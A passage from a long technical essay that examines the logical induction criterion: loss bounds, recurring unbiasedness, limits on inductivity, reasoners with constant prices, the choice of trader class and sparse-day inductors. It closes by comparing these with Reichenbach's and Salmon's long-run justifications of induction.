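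A market can also have the bound and still fail the criterion. A version of LIA that stops adding traders at some point has the same ceilings for all the traders it includes, but it fails the criterion because of those it leaves out. The loss bound therefore comes from how LIA combines traders and sets prices, not from non-exploitability in the limit.

The bound could itself serve as a standard. A market would meet it if, for a fixed programming language, no efficient trader with a program of $\ell$ bits whose losses stay below $b$ dollars ever wins more than $3\cdot2^{\ell+b}$ dollars from its trades on day $\ell$ and after. Any such market also meets the logical induction criterion, because a trader that exploited the market would eventually exceed this limit. The version of LIA with weights based on program length meets the standard, so a computable reasoner can satisfy it.

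The late starter does not meet this bound. Consider a trader that orders $2^n$ shares of "1+1=2" on day $n$ if the price is zero, and reduces its order to nothing as the price rises to $4^{-n}$ dollars. Its total spending always stays below a dollar. If its program has 1,000 bits, its ceiling is $3\cdot2^{1001}$ dollars. It collects $2^{1000}$ free shares from the late starter on day 1,000, and the number doubles on each of the next two days, which puts the trader over the ceiling on day 1,002.

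This answers much of IAFF User 240's complaint, but only by adding to the criterion. The argument for non-exploitability allows any finite loss while the reasoner learns, so it gives no reason to prefer a ceiling of $3\cdot2^{\ell+b}$ to a higher one, or to protect a reasoner better against short programs than against long ones. The usual reason for favouring short programs is Occam's razor, the expectation that simple patterns are more common or more important than complicated ones. Someone who accepts the stricter standard has to defend that expectation, and a choice of programming language, on other grounds.

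## Errors that may recur for ever

A loss bound limits how much each trader can win, but a reasoner can be wrong without any trader winning much from it. The late starter's errors end after an early stretch, but a logical inductor may go on making other errors of this kind about new sentences for ever.

The natural defence is that an error no feasible opponent can exploit shows ignorance rather than irrationality. An ignorant reasoner lacks the information or computing time to do better, while an irrational one misuses what it has. How well this defence works depends on why the opponent can't exploit the error.

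### Average errors that keep returning to zero

Suppose a reasoner prices the $n$th sentence of an efficiently computable list on day $n$, and the axioms prove or disprove every sentence on the list. Let $t_n$ be 1 if the $n$th sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The error is the price minus $t_n$, so pricing a false sentence at 50 cents gives an error of +0.5. If the average error stays well above zero, the reasoner is biased towards believing these sentences.

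One would like the average error to tend to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something weaker, which they call recurring unbiasedness. For any logical inductor, the average

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i)-t_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

has 0 as a limit point, meaning that it comes as close to 0 as one likes infinitely often. In between, it can be far from 0. The weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum, and must be efficiently computable from the market's prices. They make it possible to examine part of a list, such as the sentences priced above 50 cents.

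Their example of a badly behaved list is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in block $k$ claims that the digit of π in position $A(k,k)$ is even, where $A$ is the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is greater than $10^{10^{10^{19000}}}$. A reasoner that can't calculate or predict a digit should price its whole block at 50 cents, and will be wrong by 50 cents in the same direction throughout the block. The table shows the average error for an invented run of answers.

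| Block | Sentences in the block | Answer | Sentence at which the average error is 0 | Average error at the end of the block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | False | none | +0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | True | 2nd | −0.41 |
| 3 | 100 | False | 20th | +0.41 |
| 4 | 1,000 | True | 202nd | −0.41 |
| 5 | 10,000 | False | 2,020th | +0.41 |

The average returns to 0 whenever the answer changes from one block to the next, but never stays there. If the answers alternated, a trader could exploit the pattern and the market would have to learn it. When the answers are unpredictable, the swings come at irregular times but still go on for ever.

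### Why unsettled bets protect the market

A trader can profit if the average error never returns to 0. Suppose the average stays above 0.1 from some point on. After day 1,000, the trader sells 1/100,000 of a share in each new sentence until day 100,000. It sells less than one share in total, so it risks less than a dollar. By day 100,000, the errors add up to more than 10,000, and at most 1,000 of that comes from before the trader started. The trader is therefore at least 9 cents up once the deductive process has settled all the sentences. It can then repeat the plan without limit, each time over a much longer stretch.

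This plan fails on the blocks, because a stretch of selling may end when the average is near 0 or below it. Trading within a single block doesn't work either. Suppose the tenth block, which has a billion sentences, is false. Until the deductive process settles the digit, there are plausible worlds in which all billion sentences are true, so selling a share in each would put half a billion dollars at risk. A trader that will risk only one dollar can sell just two shares before it has to wait. It eventually wins one dollar, even though the market has made a billion errors. To win without limit, it would have to keep choosing the right side more often than the wrong one, which it can't do if the digits look random to every efficient method.

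The average error does tend to 0 when feedback is timely. In the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call unbiasedness from feedback, the weights pick out sentences only on widely spaced days $f(1), f(2), f(3), \dots$. The truth of the sentence priced on day $f(n)$ must be computable in time roughly proportional to $f(n+1)$, so a trader can learn the result of one bet before making the next. For the blocks, such days would have to be extremely far apart.

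The market still has to get the price right, because if the price stayed at 60 cents, a trader that waited for each digit before betting again would profit on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence tends to 50 cents by day $n$, provided that the digits look random when tested this patiently. The average error can therefore swing for ever even though nothing is wrong with the prices.

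### The same problem in forecasting

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show that this difficulty can arise without markets or logic. In their example, forecasters predict a fair coin once, a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about that coin. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty has a squared error of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails.

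Since the latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, the gambler's average loss is at most about 0.1 after a head and at least about 0.9 after a tail. The gambler therefore has a lower average loss than the ideal forecaster about half the time, for ever. Nobody can reliably match both this gambler and one who always predicts tails, because that would require favouring the correct outcome on every coin.

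Weighting the $n$th prediction in proportion to $1/n$ makes each coin count about equally in this example, but this fails if the $k$th coin comes up for prediction $10^{10^k}$ times. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare two forecasters only on a chain of predictions, each made after the forecasters have seen the result of the one before. Their algorithm, EvOp, uses these comparisons to choose which forecaster to follow. If some forecaster on its list makes the best possible predictions on part of a sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to that forecaster's.

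The drawback is slow convergence. The first ten coins account for 1,111,111,111 predictions, of which at most ten can count. For a finite list of forecasters, the time to converge depends on applying a delay function repeatedly, and more certainty requires more applications. If that function is $2^n$, the values grow as fast as the waiting times in the argument for provability induction. The three researchers remark that to call such bounds weak "is an understatement".

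The defence from ignorance is convincing here. Any reasoner that couldn't predict the digits or coins would have the same swings in its record, so the swings aren't evidence of a mistake. Someone who made a billion decisions using the prices in one block could still suffer badly, but they could see the risk in a logical inductor's other prices. The inductor learns that neighbouring sentences in a block are either both true or both false, so it prices "both are true" at about 50 cents instead of 25, which shows that the billion decisions amount to one large gamble.

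### Patterns that no efficient trader can find

No reasonable standard can forbid all errors that recur for ever, because any computable reasoner must make some of them. For each day $n$, take the self-referential sentence "my price on day $n$ is below 50 cents". Any price the reasoner gives it that day is wrong by at least 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the $n$th such sentence tends to 50 cents, which makes the error about as small as it can be.

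Other errors concern patterns that a program can produce but an efficient trader can't predict. A program can produce such a sequence of 0s and 1s by working against a list of efficient strategies that bet on the next term at even odds. Strategy $k$ joins on day $k$ with $2^{-k}$ dollars and can never stake more than it has. Each day the program works out all the bets and chooses the term with less money on it. The strategies never gain money in total, so none of them can ever have more than a dollar.

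The sequence is determined, and anyone who could run the program in time would win every bet. But the program must simulate more and more strategies, and its running time grows faster than any polynomial. If the list includes strategies that use the market's prices, the sequence looks random to every efficient method that the theorem on statistical patterns considers. A logical inductor's price on day $n$ for "the $n$th term is 1" therefore approaches 50 cents as $n$ grows. The deductive process eventually corrects each price, but by then the market has made the same error about many later terms.

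The defence from ignorance is weaker in this case. The traders lack the computing time to find the pattern, but the reasoner may have enough. LIA does far more computing than any one trader, so it might have had time to run the program but spent that time on something else. If so, it could have avoided the error, and the traders' inability to exploit the error is no excuse.

Some gap between what the traders can find and what the market could have computed always remains, even if one allows more powerful traders, such as those that take $2^n$ steps on day $n$. LIA's construction works for any list of traders that a program can write out, but the market needs still more computing power to withstand the more powerful traders, and one can build a new pattern that defeats the new list.

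Polynomial time is also a poor guide to which opponents are feasible in practice. One pattern might take $n^{12}$ steps to detect on day $n$, and another $n^{\log_2 n}$. On day 1,000 the first takes $10^{36}$ steps and the second about $10^{30}$, and the second takes fewer steps until day 4,096. Yet the criterion's guarantee that the reasoner will eventually learn a pattern covers only the first. The claim that no efficiently computable trader can use an error is about how computing time grows in the long run, so it can be true of an error that a real opponent could use today.

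### True generalisations that stay uncertain

The remaining kind of error concerns a single sentence whose price never becomes right. The slow program discussed earlier, which always outputs 0, 1 or 2, provides an example. A logical inductor learns to believe the claims about particular inputs before they are proved. But the general claim, "for every input, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", is unprovable, so by non-dogmatism its final price must be less than a dollar. This holds however many inputs the reasoner has seen proofs for.

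The claim is true, but a trader that buys a share every day doesn't exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. Even when the axioms have settled everything they can, there are still plausible worlds in which the claim is false. These worlds satisfy all the axioms, but they also contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The program might misbehave on a non-standard input, and checking ordinary inputs can never rule that out.

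The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an example. For any computable function $f$, however fast-growing, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. But it never approaches certainty that there is no such proof of any length. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the final price of this general claim need not be particularly high.

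Hanti Lin draws a similar distinction for ordinary induction. After seeing many black ravens, one might infer that all ravens are black, or only that the ravens one observes in future will be black. Lin notes that most work on this kind of inference concerns weaker conclusions like the second. In mathematics, logical inductors achieve something like the weaker inference but not the stronger one.

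Gaifman inductivity is the demand for the full inference. A reasoner has this property if its belief in a true claim of the form "for every $x$, $\psi(x)$" approaches certainty as it sees all the instances. It is closely related to a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964 and that *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends to a richer logic. For the whole numbers, the condition amounts to

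$$P(\text{for every } x,\ \psi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(\psi(0)\text{ and }\psi(1)\text{ and }\dots\text{ and }\psi(n)\big).$$

If every instance has probability 1, the right-hand side is 1, so the general claim must have probability 1 too. A logical inductor's final prices violate this condition for the slow program.

### Why no computable reasoner can have everything

In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a limit on computable probabilities that converge and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, according to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014). If these probabilities are inductive, meaning that they approach 1 for every true claim of the form "for every $x$, a certain check succeeds", they must approach arbitrarily low values for some short true claims of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ for which a certain check succeeds".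 The claim that there is always a larger prime has the second form.

To see how the conflict arises, suppose the reasoner is inductive and let $G$ be a sentence about its own price that amounts to "for every $k$, my price falls below $1/k$ dollars on some day after day $k$".

1. If $G$ were false, there would be some $k$ for which the price of $G$ is at least $1/k$ on every day after day $k$.
2. That is a true generalisation about days, each instance of which one can check by computing a price. An inductive reasoner would therefore become certain of it.
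3. The generalisation implies that $G$ is false, so a coherent reasoner's price for $G$ would tend to zero. But the price stays at or above $1/k$, which is a contradiction.

So $G$ is true, and its price therefore falls below every positive amount. Because prices converge, its final price is zero. A reliable set of axioms can't refute a true sentence, so this reasoner violates non-dogmatism. So no reasoner can be computable, non-dogmatic, inductive and even weakly coherent all at once. The argument uses coherence only to require that a reasoner who is certain of one claim give up any claim it refutes.

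Asking for high confidence instead of certainty doesn't avoid the problem if the final prices are fully coherent. Suppose every true generalisation of this checkable kind had a final price of at least 90 cents. Let $R$ amount to "my price settles permanently below 60 cents before it settles permanently above 40 cents, if it ever does the latter". Since the price converges, it must do at least one of these. If $R$ is true, its price stays below 60 cents from some day on. That fact is a true generalisation which, together with finitely many checkable facts, proves $R$. The final price of $R$ would then have to be at least 90 cents, which contradicts its staying below 60. If $R$ is false, its price stays above 40 cents from some day on. That fact helps to refute $R$, so the final price would have to be at most 10 cents, which is again a contradiction. Every logical inductor therefore leaves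 some true generalisation with a final price below 90 cents.

These results support the defence, because a failure that every computable and coherent reasoner shares can't by itself be irrational. A reasoner that kept inductivity by pricing every generalisation at a dollar until a counterexample turned up would also be certain of false generalisations whose first counterexamples are extremely large. A trader with an efficient list of these could exploit it by selling it shares at a dollar. Logical inductors learn to disbelieve the generalisations on such lists before the counterexamples turn up, but they give up certainty about some true generalisations.

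But the results don't justify every price that the criterion allows. One can build a logical inductor whose final price for the claim about the slow program is one cent, by giving LIA's combined trader an extra trader that buys the claim below one cent and sells it above. If the price settled anywhere else, this extra trader would gain without limit in some plausible worlds, and LIA sets prices that prevent this. The resulting reasoner is nearly certain of each instance by the relevant day but gives the generalisation a probability of 1%.

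A mathematician who reasoned like this about ordinary numbers would seem to be ignoring good evidence. The reasoner has plenty of evidence, and the traders are powerless only because bets on the generalisation never pay out. The best defence is that the price is the reasoner's probability that the claim holds in whichever numbers the axioms happen to describe, including non-standard ones, and instances among the ordinary numbers needn't be much evidence about the rest. One cent may then be a permissible opinion, but nobody should use it as the probability that some ordinary input will make the program misbehave.

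## Sensible reasoners that fail the criterion

The late starter meets the logical induction criterion although it reasons badly for longer than the age of the universe. The criterion could still be necessary for rationality, even if it is not sufficient, unless a good reasoner can fail it. There are at least two candidates for such a reasoner: one whose beliefs are already as good as they could become, and an algorithm whose prices match LIA's for longer than anyone could watch.

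### Beliefs that never change

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that any reasoner whose prices stay the same every day fails the criterion. The argument is short for Peano arithmetic if the prices are computable. To meet the criterion, they would have to be exactly a dollar for theorems and less for everything else, so a program could use them to decide what is provable, which no program can do. The post's argument also covers uncomputable prices, and theories so simple that provability is easy to decide.

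Suppose the language has a symbol for each of an endless series of coin tosses, and the axioms don't mention these symbols. The possible results form a binary tree. Stage $m$ has $2^m$ sentences, one for each possible sequence of results in the first $m$ tosses, and exactly one of them is true. For example, the sentences at stage 1 are "the first toss is heads" and "the first toss is tails".

If the prices at some stage don't add up to a dollar, a trader can buy or sell the whole stage every day and profit without limit. The same goes for a sentence whose price differs from the total price of the two sentences that extend it by one toss. So suppose that the prices respect all these relationships. A trader can then work down the tree:

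1. The two prices at stage 1 add up to a dollar, so one of them is at most 50 cents. The trader buys a share of that sentence.
2. Two sentences at stage 2 extend the one it has just bought. Their prices add up to at most 50 cents, so one of them costs at most 25 cents. The trader buys a share of that one too.
3. It continues in this way, paying at most $2^{-m}$ dollars at stage $m$.

The total cost is at most

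$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1\text{ dollar}.$$

Each sentence the trader buys implies the earlier ones, so all its shares can pay out together. If the tosses follow its path down the tree, its shares are worth $m$ dollars after $m$ stages, and its net worth is at least $m-1$ dollars. The axioms never rule out that series of tosses. The trader never loses more than a dollar, and its plausible winnings have no limit, so it exploits the market.

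This trader isn't quite legitimate, because it switches abruptly from one branch to the other when their prices cross. The post uses a different trader, which goes through all the sentences in the tree, one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. It buys at most $2n$ shares on day $n$, so the order stays finite even if the price is zero. At every stage it reaches some sentence that costs at most $2^{-m}$ dollars, so its dollar buys at least $2^m$ shares. In any given world it is down a dollar most of the time, but in some worlds its net worth reaches higher and higher peaks, which is enough for exploitation.

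The post builds its tree for arithmetic from claims that stronger and stronger theories are consistent, but a comment points out that some combinations of these claims are impossible. For example, if Peano arithmetic remains consistent when one adds the claim that it is consistent, then it must be consistent on its own. A trader that followed an impossible branch would end up with worthless shares. The commenter suggests using self-referential sentences instead. Symbols that the axioms don't mention also avoid the problem.

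### The final beliefs of a logical inductor

A logical inductor's prices converge to final prices that are perfectly coherent. A reasoner that posted those final prices from the first day would fail the criterion that the inductor satisfies, because its prices would never change and a trader could exploit them. No program could post these prices, so the reasoner isn't a market in the strict sense, but the definition of exploitation still applies to them.

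The logical inductor avoids exploitation because its prices keep changing. A trader can see only the current prices, and the branch that is cheapest today may not be cheapest later. If the trader has to change branches, it may sell its old shares for less than it paid.

The perfect beliefs are probably not at fault here. The trader that works down the tree pays at most a dollar for all its shares, so by the reasoner's own probabilities its average payout is at most a dollar. Its chance of ever collecting 1,000 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, and its chance of collecting an unlimited amount is zero. The post adds that no program can print the series of tosses that would make this trader rich. If a program could, the property called uniform non-dogmatism would keep the final prices along that series above some fixed positive amount.

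The person who sees a million heads and still expects tails half the time also has constant prices. But they can lose without limit if the coin always lands heads, a very simple pattern. The definition of exploitation doesn't distinguish this failure to learn from the harmless way the perfect beliefs fail the criterion.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition. One is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity in some world, not just reach higher and higher peaks. This excludes the trader that buys and sells back each day, but not the one that works down the tree, whose shares keep adding up. The commenter sketches a continuous version of that second trader, which sells a branch back if it proves too expensive, but leaves out some details.

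The other suggestion is to ignore winnings in a set of worlds that has probability zero by some suitable measure. But if that measure is the reasoner's own probabilities, the reasoner would be allowed to price an unrefuted sentence at zero forever, because it loses money only in worlds it considers impossible. The criterion would then no longer require non-dogmatism.

For a theory about coin tosses alone, one could instead count only series of tosses that a program can print, which fits the post's remark that some worlds are impossible to name. The perfect beliefs would then pass. If their prices along such a series never fall below $\varepsilon$ dollars and a trader never loses more than $b$ dollars, the trader can't have more than $b/\varepsilon$ dollars when that series comes up, because its holdings have an average value of zero at the reasoner's prices. The person who ignores the million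 heads would still fail. This remedy doesn't carry over directly to Peano arithmetic, because no program can print a consistent set of answers to all arithmetical questions.

### Demski's weaker criterion

At least one forum participant gave up on logical induction because of the constant-price result. Abram Demski, who proved the 2013 impossibility theorem with Will Sawin, finds the result puzzling but not damning. He suspects it troubles people because they expect learning to lead towards a state of maximal knowledge. Logical inductors fit that expectation in another way, since they come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones.

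Demski also recalls an unpublished theorem about a weaker criterion that allows constant prices, and credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. The theorem treats a reasoner as a rule for setting prices based on what the deductive process has released so far. A rule is *universal* for a criterion if it meets that criterion on every deductive process. As Demski remembers it, any rule that is universal for the weaker criterion is also universal for the original one. The only extra reasoners the weaker criterion admits would then be those tailored to particular deductive processes. Demski thinks such reasoners have foreknowledge instead of doing induction, and that the 2016 paper should have focused on the universal version.

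This theorem should count as a conjecture for now. Demski stated it from memory, warned that it might need further technical assumptions, and later said when asked that it had not been written up. There still seems to be no published proof, or even an exact definition of the weaker criterion.

A computable rule that changes its prices only when the deductive process releases new results about the tosses can be exploited. While the prices are constant, a trader spends less than a dollar betting on the first ten stages of the tree. If the deductive process then releases exactly the ten results that the trader bet on, the trader's shares are worth ten dollars. The rule posts new prices and holds them constant, and the trader does the same with the next ten tosses. A computable deductive process can repeat this forever, because it can compute from the rule which branch will be cheapest.

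In this case the trader's bets actually pay out, so the reasoner would fail any reasonable weakening of the criterion. Constant prices are harmless only if the reasoner can be sure that the deductive process will never release such results. The objection that the criterion is too strict therefore holds for the version that considers a single deductive process, but it is much weaker against the universal version, which better fits the idea of a reasoner that has to learn.

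### An algorithm that stops adding traders

The other candidate is the version of LIA that stops adding traders at some enormous number. It fails the criterion, although nobody would live to see its prices differ from LIA's. IAFF User 240, who raised the example, concludes that the method for combining traders is just as useful with the cut-off as without it.

In the forum discussion, Kosoy and the critic disagree about how much the cut-off algorithm loses. The critic points out that the theorems in the 2016 paper rely on resistance to infinitely many traders, so "almost all" of the properties are lost if only finitely many remain. Kosoy replies that the damage isn't disproportionate, because the cut-off algorithm still withstands every trader it includes. Provability induction, for instance, needs one trader for each list of theorems and each tolerance. If the algorithm includes the trader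 that enforces a tolerance of one cent on some list, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still eventually stays within a cent of a dollar. The algorithm loses only finer tolerances and the patterns that later traders would have found.

A cut-off can exclude quite simple patterns, because even short programs come late in a list ordered by length. The first $10^{100}$ programs are all about 330 bits or shorter. But this is no reason to prefer LIA in practice, since LIA adds one trader a day and would take $10^{100}$ days to get past those programs.

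A defender of the criterion can say that the cut-off algorithm deserves to fail because it has a permanent blind spot. But any physical reasoner has the same defect, since a machine with a fixed amount of memory can represent only finitely many strategies. The defender's best reply is that the criterion applies to the method, not the machine. A pocket calculator that can't display more than ten digits may still use a correct method of addition. But one could also excuse the cut-off algorithm as a correct method with a limit on its size. If the defender accepts that excuse, failing the criterion no longer shows that a reasoner is using a bad method.

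Kosoy's reply suggests that identifying which traders can exploit a reasoner is more informative than asking whether any efficient trader can.

### Which traders should count?

The criterion has to limit the traders in some way. Suppose a computable market's price for some asset changes every day. A trader with unlimited computing time can run the market's program one day ahead, then buy if the price is about to rise and sell if it is about to fall. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) shows that such a trader gains every day if trading is free. The trader has to be designed for that particular market, but a market is exploitable if even one such trader exists.

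Daily gains don't always add up to unlimited winnings, because the price changes may shrink quickly. But a trader with unlimited time can bet on sentences such as "my price on day $n$ is below 50 cents". It runs the market's program to find the price in advance, so it knows whether the sentence is true and makes at least 50 cents on a share. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it never risks more than a dollar and its winnings have no limit. So every computable market has a computable trader that can exploit it.

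Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, and it is still the standard limit on traders. For example, Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety*, defines logical induction with polynomial-time traders.

An alternative is to grade reasoners by the traders they can withstand. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this for the probabilities that language models give to related claims. Its traders differ in how many claims they can combine in one set of bets, not in how long they can compute. Suppose a reasoner prices A at 80 cents, B at 80 cents and "A and B" at 50 cents. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting on only two of these claims. But a trader that can use all three can sell A, sell B and buy "A and B", which brings in $1.10. The trader will owe at most $1 overall, so it is guaranteed a profit of at least 10 cents.

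The reasoner in this example passes at level two and fails at level three. Dragonevskiy points out that a program can check any fixed level in polynomial time, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it. With these levels, a bounded reasoner can be rational to a degree, whereas it can only pass or fail the logical induction criterion.

### Reading a market on sparse days

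A trader's computing time depends on the day number, so the traders' strength also depends on how one divides a reasoner's thinking into days. Garrabrant makes this precise with a theorem in the forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*.

An *exponential-time inductor* is defined like a logical inductor, except that a trader may use up to $c\cdot 2^{n^c}$ steps on day $n$, for some constant $c$. If we keep only the prices of any ordinary logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, we get a new sequence whose day $n$ is day $2^{2^n}$ of the original. By the theorem, this new sequence is an exponential-time inductor, provided that we read the deductive process on the same days.

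To prove this, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the sparse market. We can build a trader for the original market that places the same orders on the sparse days and does nothing on the others, so it trades the same shares at the same prices. Between the sparse days, the deductive process can only rule out worlds, so the new trader's losses have the same bound as the old one's, and its winnings are still unbounded.

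The new trader also runs fast enough. On day $N=2^{2^n}$ it takes at most $c\cdot2^{n^c}$ steps. Since $2^n$ eventually exceeds $n^c$, this is less than $cN$ for large enough $n$, which is within polynomial time. So an efficiently computable trader would exploit the original logical inductor, which is impossible.

For a trader that takes $2^{n^2}$ steps on the $n$th sparse day, the table shows how quickly the gaps between sparse days make up for the extra computing.

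| Sparse day | Day in the original market | Steps the trader takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 34 million |
| 6 | about $1.8\times10^{19}$ | about $6.9\times10^{10}$ |

The same argument works for other limits on computing time, with sparser days for more powerful traders. But no computable choice of days is sparse enough for all computable traders at once, because some of them need more time than any given choice allows. Garrabrant combines the theorem with an idea from another post, *universal inductors*, which concerns probabilities for infinite strings of bits. Conditioning one such inductor on a theory gives a logical inductor for that theory, and reading it on sparse days gives inductors that withstand more powerful traders. (This is a different use of "universal" from Demski's.)

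The theorem makes it hard to see polynomial time as a fundamental part of rationality. The same sequence of beliefs meets the polynomial-time standard if one reads it every day and the exponential-time standard if one reads it only on sparse days. Nothing about good reasoning determines how many days an hour of thought should be divided into.

The choice of days can also decide whether a reasoner passes. Garrabrant notes that a market may be an exponential-time inductor on the sparse days even though its prices never converge on the full list of days. For example, it could post a logical inductor's prices on the sparse days and price everything at zero on the rest. This reasoner fails the criterion, but it would pass if only its prices on the sparse days counted. Whether it is sensible depends on which of its prices people have to rely on.

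In practice, nobody can get protection from more powerful traders just by reading a market less often. If each day lasted one second, the fifth sparse day would come after 136 years and the sixth after about 585 billion years. Someone who wants that protection sooner has to include the more powerful traders when building the market, which makes each day's prices take longer to compute.

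## Earlier disputes over long-run standards

Decades before the logical induction criterion was published in 2016, philosophers and statisticians were arguing about norms that apply only in the long run. Their disputes concerned rules for estimating frequencies, methods for choosing between hypotheses, Bayesian updating and tests for weather forecasters. The comparisons with logical induction are not theirs, but they encountered several of the objections that the criterion now faces and tried a number of repairs.

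### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

David Hume had argued that nobody can show, without circular reasoning, that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Hans Reichenbach accepted this in 1938 and set out to prove something weaker. He defended the *straight rule*, which estimates the long-run proportion as the proportion observed so far. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* gives an example in which 800 of 1,000 people who ate a certain mushroom died, so the straight-rule estimate of the long-run death rate is 80%.

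Reichenbach's argument has three steps:

1. As observations continue, the proportion either settles towards some limit or never settles.
2. If it settles, the straight rule's estimates approach the limit, because the estimates are just the observed proportions.
3. If it never settles, there is no limit for any method to find.

So the straight rule succeeds if any method does. Reichenbach compared someone who uses the rule to a physician who can't promise that an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

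The difficulty is that many other rules succeed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a large class of them, which add to the observed proportion a correction that shrinks to zero. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. One rule subtracts $6.9/n$ from the proportion of heads after $n$ tosses, and another adds $2.9/n$. (If the result is below 0% or above 100%, the rule uses 0% or 100%.)

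| Tosses | Heads | Straight rule | Subtracting $6.9/n$ | Adding $2.9/n$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 62 | 62% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 59.31% | 60.29% |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 60% | 59.9993% | 60.0003% |

All three rules approach the same limit, but after ten tosses they disagree almost completely. The same method works for any sample. If the proportion in a sample of $N$ tosses is $f$ and someone wants the estimate $e$, they can add $N(e-f)/n$ to the straight rule's estimate after $n$ tosses. This term equals $e-f$ when $n=N$ and approaches zero as $n$ grows. Reichenbach's argument therefore supports every possible estimate from any given sample. Nielsen and Wofsey make the point more simply in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, by changing the straight rule's estimates for only finitely many samples. Logical inductors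 have the same property, which is called closure under finite perturbations.

Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is easier to use and carries the smallest risk. Briesen adds that the other rules work only because they gradually approach the straight rule. These reasons don't follow from the aim of converging to the right limit, though they may be good reasons to prefer the straight rule. So Reichenbach needed a second standard, just as IAFF User 240 thought the logical induction criterion needed "something else".

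One can also accept that many rules pass. Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, compares choosing between the straight rule and a rule that estimates $(m+5)/n$ after $m$ heads in $n$ tosses to choosing between two sets of axioms for the same logic. Either will do if the aim is to prove the right theorems, although one may give shorter proofs. On this view, Reichenbach showed only that someone who wants to find limiting frequencies should use some rule that finds them. Huber answers Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead by comparing convergence to consistency. Convergence alone may not make a series of estimates desirable, but a series that doesn't converge is worse, just as consistency alone doesn't make beliefs good but inconsistent beliefs are bad.

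Huber's defence seems right, and it would also work for the logical induction criterion as a necessary condition. But a standard defended this way offers no guidance to someone who has seen ten tosses and must estimate now.

Reichenbach's third step has a separate problem. Even if the proportion of heads never settles, a soothsayer might predict every toss correctly. Reichenbach answered that the soothsayer's own success rate would then have a limit, which the straight rule could find. Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into *meta-induction*, which averages the forecasts of the available methods, giving more weight to those that have done better. Its success rate matches that of the best available method in the long run and can fall behind by only a bounded amount in the short run. These theorems cover a finite number of methods, while LIA does something similar with an infinite list of traders.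 In both cases, the short-run bound comes from the way of combining experts, not from the demand for success in the limit.

### Trying to single out one rule

Wesley Salmon, a leading critic of the vindication, also tried to repair it. In *On Vindicating Induction*, he argued that two further conditions eliminate the straight rule's rivals. The first is that estimates for a full set of alternatives must behave like proportions and add up to 100%. Huber's rule fails this condition because after 7 heads and 3 tails it estimates 120% heads and 80% tails.

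Salmon's other condition, *linguistic invariance*, requires that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. This excludes Laplace's rule of adding one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. Suppose that 7 of 10 balls drawn from an urn are red. If the language has only "red" and "not red", Laplace's rule estimates 8/12, or 67%, for red. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", the estimate is 8/13, or 62%.

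These conditions could lead to the straight rule if an estimate depends only on how often an outcome has occurred. The ten balls can be described in a finer language, in which each has its own shade. Each of these shades has occurred once, so they all get the same estimate. An unseen shade must get zero, since otherwise splitting it into two unseen shades would double its share. The ten estimates therefore add up to 100%, so each is 10%. Red covers seven of the shades, so it gets 70%.

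Hacking (1965), in *Salmon's Vindication*, found this conclusion remarkable enough to make its difficulties worth recording. One difficulty is a rule that puts 100% on whichever side came up last for the first $10^{100}$ tosses, and then follows the straight rule. It converges, its estimates add up to 100%, and it gives the same answers in every language. Yet after 999 heads followed by one tail, it estimates that the coin will land tails every time. Excluding this rule requires a further condition, that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, which the aim of convergence doesn't provide.

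Even a successful argument for the straight rule's uniqueness would have an awkward result, because the rule estimates 100% heads after one toss that lands heads. A frequency estimate is not quite a betting price, but anyone who used this one as a price would be treating a single toss as proof. Laplace's rule gives a more sensible 67%, but linguistic invariance rules it out.

In 1994, Juhl tried adding a requirement of speed. A rule *reaches* a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, at the earliest toss from which all its estimates stay within that distance of the limit. One rule is faster than another if it reaches some tolerance sooner on some sequence and never reaches any tolerance later on any sequence. A convergent rule is *speed-optimal* if no convergent rule is faster. Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that uncountably many other convergent rules are not, but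 left open whether speed-optimality constrains short-run behaviour.

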